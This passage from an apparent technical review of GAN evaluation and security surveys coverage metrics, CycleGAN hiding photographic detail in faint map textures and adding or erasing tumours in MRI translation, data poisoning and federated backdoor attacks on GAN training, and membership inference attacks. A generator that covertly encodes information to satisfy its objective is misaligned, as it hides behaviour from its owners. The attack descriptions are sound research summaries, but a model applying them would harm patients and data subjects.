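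Bau and colleagues then took real photographs containing people and searched for the closest image the generator could produce. Searching over latent vectors did not work for such a deep network, so they searched over the inputs to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce any image the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce an object, neither can the generator.

The reconstructions showed the same building with the people omitted rather than distorted. The search reproduced generated images almost perfectly, so it was not simply too weak, but it could still have missed a solution for a real image. The whole method depends on the segmentation network, which cannot identify objects outside its 336 categories and may mislabel objects in generated images.

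### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) replaces the single score with two, precision for realism and recall for coverage. Lin and colleagues measured recall as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues later defined it. In that version, precision is the fraction of generated samples that fall inside the neighbourhood of at least one real sample, and recall is the same measure with the two sets swapped. Each sample's neighbourhood extends to its third-nearest neighbour in its own set. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

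One test of precision and recall used truncation, which limits latent vectors to the middle of their range so that images become better but more alike. At full truncation, StyleGAN's recall was zero while its precision stayed high. BigGAN's lemon and broccoli classes had very low recall but a good FID. These classes vary little, so the FID stays low even when the generator misses most of the variation.

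Two training choices from the stability experiments also affected this balance. Cutting the weight of StyleGAN's R1 penalty by a factor of 100 raised the generator's precision and lowered its recall, as did removing the discriminator's measure of batch variety. A developer who adjusts either one to stabilize training may therefore change what the generator leaves out.

Recall also has faults. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six measures of diversity on artificial data with known right answers. In one experiment, the generator gradually lost nine of ten clusters. Recall behaved correctly when the clusters disappeared one after another but failed when all nine became rarer together. This is probably because the few samples left in a thinning cluster are far apart, so the neighbourhoods around them grow and still cover the real samples. The coverage score,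 which uses neighbourhoods around real samples instead, passed both versions but failed a related experiment in which the generator also invented clusters. All six measures depended on dataset size, and Räisä and colleagues concluded that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) tried to create an absolute score. They count the generated samples in each real sample's neighbourhood, up to five, and divide by five. They then average these values and rescale the result so that a perfect set of generated samples scores 1 and a set in which 40% of the images are noise scores 0.6.

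The best generators scored only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on faces, about 0.7 on bedrooms and 1.0 on ImageNet, and diffusion models did consistently better than GANs. A score of 0.4 means that the generated set covers the data as poorly as a mixture with 60% noise would, not that 60% of the images are bad. Salvy and colleagues note that scores rise with the size of the training set, which makes them harder to compare across datasets.

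A one-step generator can have high recall. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who had measured StyleGAN-XL's low recall, report a recall of 0.773 and an FID of 3.97 for their own one-step generator. They train it so that every real image has a generated image close to it. Recall measures almost exactly this, so the advantage over StyleGAN-XL should be checked with another metric.

Chen's own method, ZID, tests whether generated samples resemble one another more than real samples do. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. With samples of 200, ZID detected the two missing CIFAR-10 classes in 85% of trials and the 5% contraction in 97%. It can also show whether the generated set varies too little or too much, which the FID cannot.

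### Training a classifier on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, judged generators by how useful their images are for training a classifier. They replaced each ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on the generated images alone, and tested it on real photographs. The table gives the classifier's top-5 accuracy, the share of test photographs whose true class is among its five best guesses. BigGAN-deep is a deeper version of BigGAN, and VQ-VAE-2 is a generator trained without a discriminator.

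| Training images | Top-5 accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 91.47% | 2.47 |
| VQ-VAE-2's copies of the real photographs | 89.46% | 8.69 |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 77.59% | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, weak truncation (1.5) | 65.92% | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep, moderate truncation (1.0) | 62.97% | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, strong truncation (0.2) | 13.24% | 20.75 |

BigGAN-deep at moderate truncation gets a better FID than copies that look nearly identical to the original photographs, although a classifier trained on the copies is far more accurate than one trained on BigGAN-deep's images. Across the model's truncation levels, the correlation between FID and top-1 classifier accuracy was only 0.16.

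The breakdown by class is more useful to an auditor than the average. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real test photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the true accuracy for each of these classes is probably below 6%. On six other classes, including red foxes and strawberries, the classifier did slightly better than one trained on real photographs. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images scored above 0% on every class. Each class makes up only about 0.1% of ImageNet, but the test could find BigGAN-deep's four failures because the auditor requests images of every class by name.

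A class that scores 0% may still appear in the generator's output. The generator may draw balloons that all look alike, or that lack what a classifier needs to recognise real ones. A good score doesn't prove coverage. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that memorised its training set would score as well as real data, and so could one that mixed faithful images with obvious noise. The classifier needs only enough variety to separate the classes, so a generator that never draws red balloons might still score well.

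### Finding a group that makes up 1% of the data

Suppose a generator omits a group that makes up 1% of the data and is otherwise perfect. The sample sizes below are calculated for a 5% risk of a false alarm and, where it applies, a 5% risk of missing the omission.

| Audit | What the omission changes | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label and count, no labelling errors | No members instead of 1% | 299 generated |
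| Label and count, with errors | 1.0% apparent members instead of 1.9% | About 1,900 generated |
| Coverage score | Falls by about 0.01 | Several thousand real and generated |
| FID as a statistical test | Shifts the mean slightly | About 80,000 real and generated |
| Duplicate counting | Effective number of outputs falls by 1% | Over 100,000 confirmed duplicates |

The second row assumes that the labeller recognises 90% of the group's members and wrongly adds 1% of everyone else. The FID figure is a rough extrapolation from Chen's experiment, in which 200 images were enough for classes that each made up 20% of the data. A group that makes up 1% of the data shifts the mean by about a twentieth as much, so the test needs about 400 times as many images. That is about 80,000, more than CIFAR-10 contains.

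Real generators have other faults, so the last three audits are nearly useless on them. If those faults have already lowered a coverage score to 0.4, nobody can attribute a further loss of 0.01 to one missing group. Labelling and counting the generated images still works. Detecting a group that is half as common as it should be takes about 3,100 images if the labels are correct. Training a classifier on generated images also works if the generator accepts the group as an input and the auditor has about 50 real examples for testing.

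These checks only work for groups that someone has thought of. To find other missing groups, an auditor can list the real images that have no generated image in their neighbourhood and look for what they share. If each neighbourhood extends to the fifth-nearest real image and there are as many generated images as real ones, about 3% of the real images will be listed by chance even if the generator is perfect. In a set of 10,000, that is about 310 images, which could easily hide the 100 members of a missing group. Generating 100,000 images for the same 10,000 real ones removes practically all of these chance results.

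Even this fails if the features do not separate the omitted group from the rest. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, the same test detected the same kind of omission in all 50 runs with features from one audio network, but in none of 20 runs with features from another.

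## Experiments in which joint training hides or invents content without an attacker

Some generators take an image as input instead of a latent vector and translate it into another kind of image. Their outputs can pass every coverage audit and still mislead users, because those audits compare whole sets of images, whereas a user needs each output to agree with its own input.

### Translation without matched pairs

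*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of image from a separate collection of each. For example, it can learn to turn aerial photographs into street maps without any information about which map shows which place.

One generator, G, turns photographs into maps, and another, F, turns maps into photographs. Each faces its own discriminator, which compares its output with real images of the same kind. The discriminator doesn't receive the input image, so G could satisfy it with a realistic map of the wrong town. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss,

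E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁],

where x is a photograph, y is a map, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The loss is small if a round trip through both generators restores the original image. It has ten times the weight of the adversarial losses.

The round trip also protects against mode collapse. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of CycleGAN without it to label the objects in street photographs, and this version returned the same labels for every photograph. It still labelled 53% of pixels correctly, compared with 58% for the full CycleGAN, so the collapse would have been hard to detect from pixel accuracy alone.

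### Photographic detail inside maps

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they used one generator, G, to turn a new photograph into a map and the other, F, to turn that map back into a photograph, the result was nearly identical to the original. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet F restored the dots exactly.

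Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated map to find where this detail came from. Areas that had looked uniform contained a fine texture that was not in a real map.

They then added random noise to the generated map before passing it to F. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as badly as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. F therefore gets most of its information from a faint, fine pattern, and much less from the map's visible streets and buildings.

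In another experiment, Chu and colleagues linked this pattern to particular objects. They edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph and recorded how the generated map changed, then repeated this with the tree in a different place. When they added both changes to the original map, F's output contained both trees. Adding the same change to a map of somewhere else did not reliably produce a tree, so the pattern is not a fixed symbol for a tree.

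### Why the round trip rewards hidden detail

Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. If G drew only what real maps contain, F would have to guess the rest.

Suppose roofs are equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 255, and the map shows all of them at grey level 200. F's best output is the middle of the range, which is wrong by 64 levels on average. If G instead uses levels 200, 201, 202 and 203 for the four quarters of the range, F's average error falls to 16. Using four levels in each of the three colour channels gives 64 combinations and reduces the error to about 1. Changing the map by at most three levels per channel removes nearly all of the loss from roof brightness.

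Such codes develop easily in training because both generators change together. G learns to make small changes that affect F's output, while F becomes more sensitive to them. Chu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for a tiny change to a network's input that makes it produce a chosen output. They ran this search on F and found that the change needed to produce a chosen photograph became smaller as training progressed.

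Only the discriminator could penalise the pattern, since real maps don't contain it. But CycleGAN's discriminator judges small overlapping patches, and Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that it never receives real and generated images of the same content. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator of limited size can also miss differences, no matter how much data it receives.

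*AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this experiment as a case in which a model satisfied its training objective without learning the intended transformation. Nobody planted the pattern, but the generator still does something its owner may not know about. Someone who publishes a generated map to withhold details of a site could be revealing much of the photograph to any reader who has F, at least if the file keeps the fine texture.

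### Measured remedies

Bashkirova and colleagues tested two ways to discourage hidden patterns. One adds random noise to the translated image before F translates it back, so that F cannot rely on faint details. The other adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives the original image and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction.

To measure the hidden information, they replaced each colour in a translated image with the nearest colour that real maps use, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. This replacement removes a faint pattern but keeps the visible map. The table also gives the average accuracy of the translated labels over all classes, such as roads and buildings. The game scenes come from *Grand Theft Auto V*. Pix2pix is a GAN that trains on matched pairs.

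| Training | Rise in error, game scenes | Rise in error, aerial photographs | Accuracy, game scenes | Accuracy, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| pix2pix | – | – | 40.4% | 30.1% |

Both remedies considerably reduced the hidden information, but the translations improved by less than 1.5 percentage points. In three of the four tests, Bashkirova and colleagues also lowered the weight of the cycle-consistency loss, which would by itself reduce how strongly training rewards hiding information. The cleanest comparison is the test with noise on aerial photographs, where the weight stayed the same and the measure of hidden information fell by 44%.

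A good reconstruction is poor evidence that the translation was correct. In one game scene, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet it restored the car perfectly when it translated the labels back.

Bashkirova and colleagues also translated images of one computer-generated actor into another, a task where each image has a single correct counterpart. CycleGAN's reconstructions were again much more sensitive to noise than those of the models with either remedy. This suggests that a faint pattern can appear even when the translation doesn't need to discard anything.

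Medical researchers still encounter this problem. In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) used CycleGAN to make kidney slides with various stains look as if they had been stained with PAS. They then used a network trained on labelled PAS slides to find glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in the translated slides. The scores below account for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1.

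| Training | Stains similar to PAS | Stains that mark only specific features |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| With noise | 0.872 | 0.709 |
| With an extra image channel | 0.867 | 0.652 |
| With a segmentation loss | 0.853 | 0.720 |
| With a domain-shift loss | 0.856 | 0.730 |

Chu and colleagues had suggested the extra channel as a place to store information that would otherwise go into the visible image. Adding the channel made detection worse for the more difficult stains. Nisar and colleagues think that the generator G also moved useful biological features into that channel, where the detection network could not use them.

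The study's own domain-shift loss compares translated slides with real PAS slides using the internal features of a segmentation network. It did best on the difficult stains, but the evaluation also relies on a segmentation network trained on PAS slides, so part of the gain may come from producing images that suit such networks. The translations looked realistic under every method, so inspecting them by eye would not have shown which method to trust.

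### Tumours that appear and disappear

A translation can also change the content a person sees. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) translated brain MRI scans from FLAIR to T1, two image types that show the same tissue with different contrast. Their synthetic dataset had a matching T1 image for every FLAIR image, so they could compare each translation with the correct answer.

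They started with 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. For CycleGAN, half of the FLAIR training images always showed tumours, while the share of T1 images with tumours ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They also trained a GAN whose discriminator receives matched FLAIR and T1 images, and a network without a discriminator that only minimises pixel differences from the correct T1 image. They trained each of the three methods at 11 proportions, for a total of 33 models.

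A separate classifier then labelled each translated test image as with or without a tumour. With CycleGAN, the share labelled as having a tumour rose with the share of T1 training images that had one. The model whose T1 training images had no tumours removed tumours from slices that had them, and the model whose T1 training images all had tumours added them to healthy slices.

The classifier was only 80% accurate, but its errors can't easily explain this trend, because the same classifier was used on translations of the same 300 image slices each time. The visible changes in the images also fit the trend. Cohen and colleagues chose an extreme case, which they call a caricature, and trained only one model for each method and proportion, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its likely size in a hospital.

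The paired GAN's diagnoses were more stable, although its pixel error still changed with the training data. The network without a discriminator was the most consistent, and failed on tumours only if it had never trained on any. After training only on slices with tumours, it could still translate healthy slices, probably because slices with tumours also contain healthy tissue.

In the paired experiments, the FLAIR and T1 training sets always had the same share of images with tumours, whereas CycleGAN usually translated between sets with different shares. This comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of pairing.

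### Why matching distributions changes a diagnosis

Suppose half of the FLAIR images but only 10% of the T1 images show a tumour. If G preserves every tumour, tumours are five times as common in its output as in real T1 images. The best discriminator then gives a translated image about a 17% probability of being real if it shows a tumour, and 64% if it doesn't. G can therefore improve its objective by removing tumours from the images it translates.

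To match the T1 distribution exactly, G has to remove tumours from the images of at least 80% of the patients who have them. If 90% of the T1 images show tumours, it has to add tumours to the images of at least 80% of the healthy patients. Training corrects an ordinary digit generator in the same way when it draws too few sevens. That correction is right for digits because no particular latent vector has to produce a seven, whereas a patient's scan already determines whether the translation should contain a tumour.

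The round trip should discourage this change, because F has to restore the tumour. But a small tumour affects only a few pixels, and G could also store it in a faint pattern. Cohen and colleagues mention that G can encode information this way, but they did not test whether G did so in their experiment.

People judging realism can make the same mistake as the discriminator. When Zhu and colleagues showed participants pairs of maps, one real and one generated by CycleGAN, the participants chose the generated map as the real one in about 23% of trials. This test measures whether a map looks real, not whether its streets exist at the place in the photograph.

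### Wrong translations with a perfect loss

Equal shares of tumours don't guarantee a correct translation either. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that CycleGAN's basic objective can have many perfect solutions, most of them wrong. Let φ be a reversible rearrangement of the input images that leaves their overall distribution unchanged. If G and F have zero loss, then so do

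G′(x) = G(φ(x)) and F′(y) = φ⁻¹(F(y)).

G′ gives the same distribution of outputs as G, because φ doesn't change the distribution of inputs. The round trip also returns the original input, because φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

Suppose half of the images of each type show a tumour, and φ swaps each tumour image with an equally common healthy one. G′ then adds a tumour to every healthy patient's image and removes every real tumour, and F′ reverses the error when it translates the image back. Neither the discriminators nor the cycle-consistency loss penalises the error.

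Zhu and colleagues had already found a milder example, in which CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate a collection of images into itself, and found that it could learn to rearrange the collection instead of leaving each image unchanged.

An extra identity loss narrows the choice by penalising G for altering an image that is already of the target type, and F likewise. Zhu and colleagues used it because CycleGAN had turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. But Moriakov and colleagues proved that, for a pair with zero basic loss, the amount a smooth φ can raise the identity loss is limited by how much φ changes the images on average. A small tumour changes few pixels, so this loss may barely discourage adding or removing one. Developers also have to give the loss a low weight when the two types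 of image look very different, as many medical images do.

These failures are separate from instability. G′ and F′ already have the lowest possible loss, so even perfectly convergent training could produce them. Gradient penalties can help training converge, but they add no information about which tumour belongs to which patient. Chu and colleagues' generators likewise made realistic images and nearly perfect reconstructions, which a developer would normally take as signs of success.

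### What pairs and constraints can fix

A few correct pairs can rule out many wrong translations. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that one pair can be enough if each part of the input affects only a limited part of the output in a suitable pattern. Their method adds a penalty that favours such local effects.

A simple case shows why one pair is so informative. Suppose an image is a single number from a bell curve with mean μ. Replacing x with 2μ − x leaves the bell curve unchanged, so matching distributions can't distinguish this reflection from the correct translation. But the reflection moves every point except μ, so a known pair at any other point rules it out. In images, the penalty on non-local effects first narrows the possible rearrangements to a limited set, and the pair then excludes the wrong ones.

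Shrestha and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, where the correct translation was to rotate each digit by 90 degrees. Methods that only matched distributions often changed one digit into another. CycleGAN had an average error of 0.60, and the new method reduced it to 0.20 with a single pair. A method that used the digit label of every training image had an error of 0.35. A harder task was to turn outlines of shoes into rotated photographs. With ten pairs, the new method reduced CycleGAN's error on a perceptual measure from 0.65 to 0.32.

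The theorem assumes that the correct translation is reversible and that applying it to the input images gives exactly the distribution of the target images. Translating photographs to maps isn't reversible, because many photographs share a map. The second assumption fails when the two sets of images have different tumour rates, as in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. The theorem also doesn't cover pairs that match inexactly, which would be common if patients move between scans.

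This ambiguity also affects methods other than GANs. Shrestha and colleagues point out that flow matching, a newer method that needs no discriminator, also matches distributions. Switching to it would avoid the difficulties of joint training but would not by itself establish which output belongs to which input.

Full pairing reduces invented content but doesn't eliminate it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, says pix2pix was more stable than CycleGAN in Cohen and colleagues' comparison but probably still invented some features. The review suggests adding a reconstruction loss for regions that experts have marked, such as tumours. This would penalise erasing a small tumour more heavily than a loss averaged over the whole image, but someone has to mark the tumours first.

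*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) also found errors in a GAN's output, even though matching images were available. Researchers blurred and shrank CT scans, then used the GAN to restore them, so they always had the correct scan. A medical officer still found many subtle irregularities in the restored scans that could matter clinically.

Average similarity scores can hide such errors. *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications* describes two models that predict how cells would look with a fluorescent stain. Their images scored 0.84 and 0.87 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, but one example merged two cells clearly separate in the real image. Merging two cells changes few pixels but makes the cell count wrong.

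*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) still lists distribution matching and limited or biased training data as causes of invented or missing features. It cites Cohen and colleagues' experiment as an example and reports that the field needs standard tests to identify and measure such errors.

Even a perfect training method cannot recover information that the input doesn't contain. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) gives the example of producing a CT scan, which shows anatomy, from a PET scan, which shows the uptake of a radioactive tracer. The physics of the two scans differs so much that the PET scan does not determine a unique CT scan. The paper warns readers to expect invented content here and advises against using generative models for such tasks.

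## Experiments that attack training or exploit what it memorises

The failures described so far did not require an attacker. An attacker who can alter the training data can also damage a generator, and one who obtains the trained networks may be able to find out whose data they were trained on.

### Poisoned data in four kinds of GAN

Data poisoning reaches a GAN through its discriminator, the only network that receives training data. If altered images cause the discriminator to learn wrong scores, the generator is then trained on those scores.

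Rudavskyy and Miri, in *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this in 2022 on four designs, CGAN, AC-GAN, WGAN and WGAN-GP. CGAN gives both networks the class of each image, and AC-GAN adds a part that has to identify the class. The attacker knows the GAN's design and settings but not its weights, and controls 10% or 20% of the training images. One version of the attack replaces real images with crude generated ones that a discriminator mistakes for real. The other alters real images so that a discriminator scores them too low. Rudavskyy and Miri trained each of the 32 combinations of design, attack, percentage and dataset (MNIST or Fashion-MNIST) 50 times.

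They counted an attack as successful only if it raised the FID clearly above two baselines: training on clean data, and training on data with the same share of crude images but no adversarial alteration. They considered a rise clear if the middle halves of the 50 scores did not overlap.

| Design | Successful attacks on MNIST (of 4) | Successful attacks on Fashion-MNIST (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 0 | 0 |
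| AC-GAN | 3 | 1 |
| WGAN | 1 | 0 |
| WGAN-GP | 4 | 4 |

Rudavskyy and Miri conclude that more complex losses are easier to attack. Four designs are too few to establish this, and the test may be biased towards this result, because it detects damage more easily in designs whose scores vary little from run to run. CGAN's zero means only that the careful alterations did not do clearly more harm than both baselines, so bad data may still have harmed it.

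Even where the attack worked, the extra harm could be small. Rudavskyy and Miri estimated what would happen if the developer first filtered the data, accepting the loss of 20% to 30% of the clean images. Only three attacks survived, all on WGAN-GP with clothing images. With 20% altered data, the median FID was 130 or 124, depending on the attack, compared with 119 for crude images alone. They projected these scores from the earlier runs instead of retraining. The filter also relied on the GAN they had used to prepare the attack, which they admit may make detection look easier than it is.

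An attacker also needs a lot of access, since ten per cent of MNIST's training set is 6,000 images. Rudavskyy and Miri judged such attacks hard to carry out in practice.

### One malicious hospital out of four

Federated training gives an attacker this access more easily, because each participant supplies data that nobody else can inspect. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, simulate four hospitals that jointly train a generator of skin-lesion images. Each hospital has 1,000 images and its own discriminator, which it does not share. After every pass through the local data, a central server averages the four generators' weights and sends the result back.

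One hospital is malicious. It follows the training procedure exactly, but every image it trains on has the same small coloured mark in a corner. The mark covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, or 0.39% of the area. This was enough to ruin the shared generator:

| Training | FID |
|---|---|
| No attack | 121.76 |
| Attack, no defence | 393.86 |
| Attack, with detection by the server | 131.72 |
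| Attack, with WGAN-GP at every hospital | 110.40 |
| Attack, with both defences | 102.53 |

The attacker aims only to make the generator useless. Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack, although no secret input triggers hidden behaviour.

The mark works by making the malicious hospital's discriminator too good. All the hospital's real images have the mark and early generated ones don't, so the discriminator can separate them using one corner of the image. Its loss fell to almost zero at the start of training, while the other hospitals' losses fluctuated normally. A nearly perfect discriminator gives the generator little useful correction, as Arjovsky and Bottou had shown for unattacked GANs. Averaging then spreads the damage to the other hospitals.

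The first defence looks for this pattern. Each hospital reports its generator's loss, and after ten rounds the server begins to flag outliers and reduce their weight in the average. The reduction grows with every flag. Under Jin and Li's formula, a hospital flagged ten times has about 0.3% of the weight of one never flagged.

The second defence replaces the original loss with WGAN-GP, which still gives the generator a usable gradient when the discriminator is very good. The FID was then better than with the original loss and no attack, but the mark remained visible in some generated images. A developer who checked only the FID would have accepted this generator. The better gradient may also have helped the generator learn to draw the mark. There was no WGAN-GP run without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from resisting the attack and how much from a better training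 method.

Rudavskyy and Miri damaged WGAN-GP more reliably than any other design they attacked. The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. One makes the discriminator too good at separating images and the other trains it to give wrong scores, so a loss that helps against the first won't necessarily help against the second.

*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2022), a longer study, added chest X-rays, larger marks and three rival defences. It measured the perceptual distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. On chest X-rays, this distance averaged 0.40 without an attack. Under attack, it was 0.41 with detection by the server, 0.64 with retraining of the finished generator on clean images, 0.65 with random flipping or rotation of the training images, and 0.79 with a method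 that adjusts the averaging step. Larger marks did not always do more harm, as the medium size was the most damaging on skin images.

The longer study also measured the harm to a diagnostic classifier. With 500 real skin images per class, the classifier was 73% accurate. Adding images from the defended generator raised this to 80%. With more than 200 real images per class, adding images from the attacked generator gave lower accuracy than any other option, including using no generated images.

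### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

GANs often fail for innocent reasons, so a developer whose training run produces poor images may change the settings and try again without suspecting the data. Rudavskyy and Miri raise the possibility that an operator who sees odd results, but no sign that they are deliberate, will skip further security checks and use the output.

The reported signs overlap considerably:

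| Sign | Without an attacker | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's loss | Usually fluctuates, but can fall to almost zero | Fell to almost zero at the malicious hospital |
| Variety | Falls in mode collapse and mode dropping | Inception score fell from 2.58 to 1.48 |
| FID | Changed by up to 14% between iterations of StyleGAN | Rose slightly in some attacks and tripled in the federated one |
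| Images | Noise, repetition or missing kinds | Noise and distortion, sometimes with a visible mark |

The Inception score is higher when images are both recognisable and varied, and its lowest value is 1. A drop in the score doesn't show which property was lost, and neither group of researchers counted missing modes.

In the federated experiment, only the honest hospitals' losses fluctuated, so oscillation was not a warning sign there. A loss near zero doesn't prove sabotage either, because a discriminator can become nearly perfect on ordinary data.

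Jin and Li's detector flags hospitals that differ from the others, and these may not be malicious. In their experiments, each hospital received a random share of one dataset, so the honest hospitals were unusually alike. They point out that real medical images often contain patches resembling their mark, so an honest hospital whose equipment prints a label in the corner of every scan might also be flagged. The detector also relies on most hospitals being honest and on every hospital reporting its losses truthfully.

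Rudavskyy and Miri argued that a person would be less likely to recognise their crude images as malicious, because the noise in them has no obvious pattern. They based this on their own inspection and did not test it with operators. A proper test would mix sabotaged runs with runs that failed on their own, and measure how often an operator or a detector could tell them apart. None of these studies did this, so the idea that an attacker could use instability as cover is still an inference.

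Poisoning could most plausibly pass for ordinary instability when the damage is slight. Rudavskyy and Miri needed 50 runs per setting and a clean baseline to establish differences of a few per cent, whereas a developer often has one run and no data known to be clean. Severe damage would be harder to hide, because nobody would want to use a generator whose FID had tripled, and the failure would return after every restart if the bad data stayed in place.

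A failure that persists does not prove sabotage, since Huang and colleagues' runs with R1 alone kept failing even though their data were clean. Retraining without one hospital's data at a time would be a more useful check. If the failure disappears when one hospital's data are left out, those data are probably responsible, but someone would still have to find out whether the cause was an attack, a faulty scanner or an unusual group of patients.

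Good images don't prove that the training data are clean either. *VagueGAN* (Faisal and Jhuma, 2025) reports that poisoned outputs can look better than clean ones, but the evidence is weak because the experiment started from a single source image and measured the attack's success with a score devised for the paper. Jin and Li's WGAN-GP result supports the narrower claim that a good FID can coexist with a visible trace of an attack. Poisoning is still a clumsy way to plant a backdoor, because an attacker who can change only the data can't directly control what the generator learns from them.

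### How a discriminator reveals its training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a generator was trained only on scans from patients with an eye disease, knowing that someone's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

The discriminator trains on the same real images repeatedly. If it overfits, it learns to recognise those images and gives them higher scores than equally realistic images it was not trained on. (In this literature, unlike in the formulas above, a high score means "real".) An attacker who has the discriminator can score candidate images and pick those with the highest scores as the likely training images.

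Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, were the first to test such attacks on generative models. They trained DCGANs on about 1,300 photographs of faces, on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on scans of diseased retinas. The attacker had a larger collection that included the training images and knew how many to pick. The table gives the share of picks that were training images.

| What the attacker has | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retinas |
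|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Generated images and part of the data | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Generated images only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

An attacker without access to the original discriminator trained a new GAN on the generated images and used that GAN's discriminator instead. This worked for faces and CIFAR-10 but did little better than guessing for retinal images. "Part of the data" means that the attacker already knew, for up to 30% of the images, whether they had been used in training.

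Leakage grew during training. When the training set contained the ten people with the most photographs, the attack using the discriminator was 80% accurate after 100 passes through the data and 98% accurate after 400. The generated images improved over the same period, so stopping early to protect privacy can produce worse images.

When the attack had access only to generated images, its advantage over guessing shrank as the training set grew. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because when 90% of the candidates are training images, guessing is already right 90% of the time and no attack can improve on it by more than 10 points. When the attack had access to the discriminator, its accuracy stayed close to 100% at every training set size tested.

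### What the generator reveals without its discriminator

Developers usually discard the discriminator, so an attack on the generator alone is more realistic. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) compares attackers who have only generated images, attackers who can also choose the latent vectors, and attackers who have the generator's weights. All three search the generator's output for the image closest to a candidate. An unusually close match suggests that the candidate was in the training set. A second generator, trained on other data, shows how close a match to expect for that image.

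Chen and colleagues measured success as the probability that the attack rates a random training image as more likely to be from the training set than a random unseen image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 512 or fewer training faces, the attack scored above 0.95 even when the attacker had access only to generated images. Success fell as the training set grew. With access to the generator's weights, the attack still worked for 20,000 faces, but only up to 8,192 medical records or 2,048 location histories. The attack was usually strongest when the attacker had access to the discriminator. Chen and colleagues warn that the risk is high for training sets below about 10,000 records, which include many medical datasets.

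The attacks also worked better when all of a person's photographs were either in the training set or outside it than when the photographs were split at random.

In these results, coverage conflicts with privacy. A generator that has dropped a kind of data cannot produce a close match for it, so it reveals less about those training images to an attacker. DCGAN, which produced poor images in this comparison, was barely vulnerable to an attacker with only generated images. A hybrid that also trains to rebuild every real image, a step meant to improve coverage, was highly vulnerable to an attacker with its weights. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) likewise found that VAEs, which train by rebuilding images, leaked more than GANs. But mode dropping does not protect the omitted images from an attacker with access to the discriminator,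 which has still trained on them.

### Newer measurements

The GANs targeted by these early attacks are now obsolete, but the discriminator is still a recognised source of leakage. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) warns that the discriminator may leak information about its training data even when the generator generalises well, so good test results for the generator do not show that the discriminator is safe to publish.

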